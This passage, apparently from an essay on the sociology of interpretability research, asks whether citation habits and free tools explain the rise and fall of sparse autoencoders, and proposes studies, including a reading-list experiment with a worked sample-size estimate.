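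But someone had to decide what to hire for, and a persuasive history could have influenced a few research leaders, who then set the agenda for everyone else. Amodei's essay came too late to be that history, since he published it in April 2025, after the surge and a month after DeepMind's retreat. The earlier papers and talks are better candidates, but they contained results as well as the history, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two.

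The history probably influenced beginners more than the people who wrote it. Nanda's reading list still contained praise for sparse autoencoders after he had become less enthusiastic about them, and his later warning against minor improvements to them makes sense only if some newcomers were still working on such improvements. These newcomers may have lost months of work because of the delay, but it probably didn't change their direction permanently, since beginners also read new papers and talk to mentors.

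The weaker assumption, that a useful concept will have a direction, has lasted much longer than the enthusiasm for dictionaries. Researchers may still hold it because the histories influenced them, or because linear probes work well and take little compute. The evidence on sparse autoencoders doesn't show which reason matters more, because none of the tests that led researchers to retreat from them compared a linear method with one designed to find curved structure.

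### Citation distortion and large fields

Researchers in other sciences have measured how a one-sided literature can develop. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg studied the claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease builds up in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them. He traced 675 citations through 242 papers. Four early papers with data supporting the claim received 94% of the citations to the primary data, while six with data against it received 6%. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding evidence, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications for research grants.

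One of these mechanisms applies well to interpretability. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers cite a theorem about a model's last layer to justify linear methods in the middle layers, so the citation gives the claim more support than the evidence does. The bias against contrary data is a weaker match, because the contrary experiments in Greenberg's case were mostly ignored, while Olah replied to the paper on weekday circles within about two months and Anthropic's researchers later studied a curve in detail. Testing a claim about muscle disease also requires tissue from patients, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can look for the circle in GPT-2.

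*Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The more papers a field published each year, the less its list of most-cited works changed. The estimated correlation between the ranking of a field's top 50 papers in one year and the next was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that people who cannot keep up with so many papers fall back on well-known ones, so new ideas struggle to get attention.

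Interpretability seems too small to show the full effect that Chu and Evans found. Even in 2025, fewer than 500 papers used the term "linear representation hypothesis". Its canon has also changed quickly, judging by the turnover between Nanda's two lists. But interpretability researchers also have to follow machine learning as a whole, which is enormous. If interpretability keeps growing at its recent rate, Chu and Evans's result will become more relevant. They measured citations, though, and someone can cite a famous paper while working on something entirely different.

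### Studies that could separate the explanations

Someone could start with Greenberg's method by collecting every paper that discusses whether features are directions, marking which ones contain relevant experiments, and comparing how often later papers cite the supporting and conflicting results. The comparison should account for publication date, since most of the conflicting results are recent. It would also have to distinguish papers that treat a conflicting result as a problem from those that only mention it.

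The effect of free tools is easier to isolate because Gemma Scope appeared on a particular date and covered particular models. If free tools drove the surge, work with sparse autoencoders should have risen on those models soon afterwards, and much less on similar models without free dictionaries. If the history was the main cause, researchers should have trained dictionaries for the other models too, at least where they could afford to.

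A course could test research taste directly by randomly assigning students to one of two reading lists. Both would teach the same methods, but only one would describe how researchers found that models represent weekdays in a circle and numbers on a helix. Every student would then propose a next experiment for the same puzzling result, such as a linear probe that works while steering fails. Judges who did not know which list each student had read would record whether the proposal tested for a curved feature.

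Such an experiment would need a fair number of people. Suppose that 30% of students with the standard list propose such a test, and that the other list raises this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of students needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

A rise to only 40% would require about 350 people in each group, more than the estimated number who do this research full-time. Several rounds of a popular course could provide enough beginners for the first case. The organisers should also follow the students for a year or two, because the projects people propose in an exercise may have little to do with the ones they choose when they also have to consider a supervisor, a deadline and the free software available.

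A pilot study with AI agents would be much cheaper, since researchers could give thousands of copies of the same model different reading lists and compare the experiments they choose. But the model would already have been trained on most of the literature, so a short reading list might affect it far less than it affects someone new to the field.
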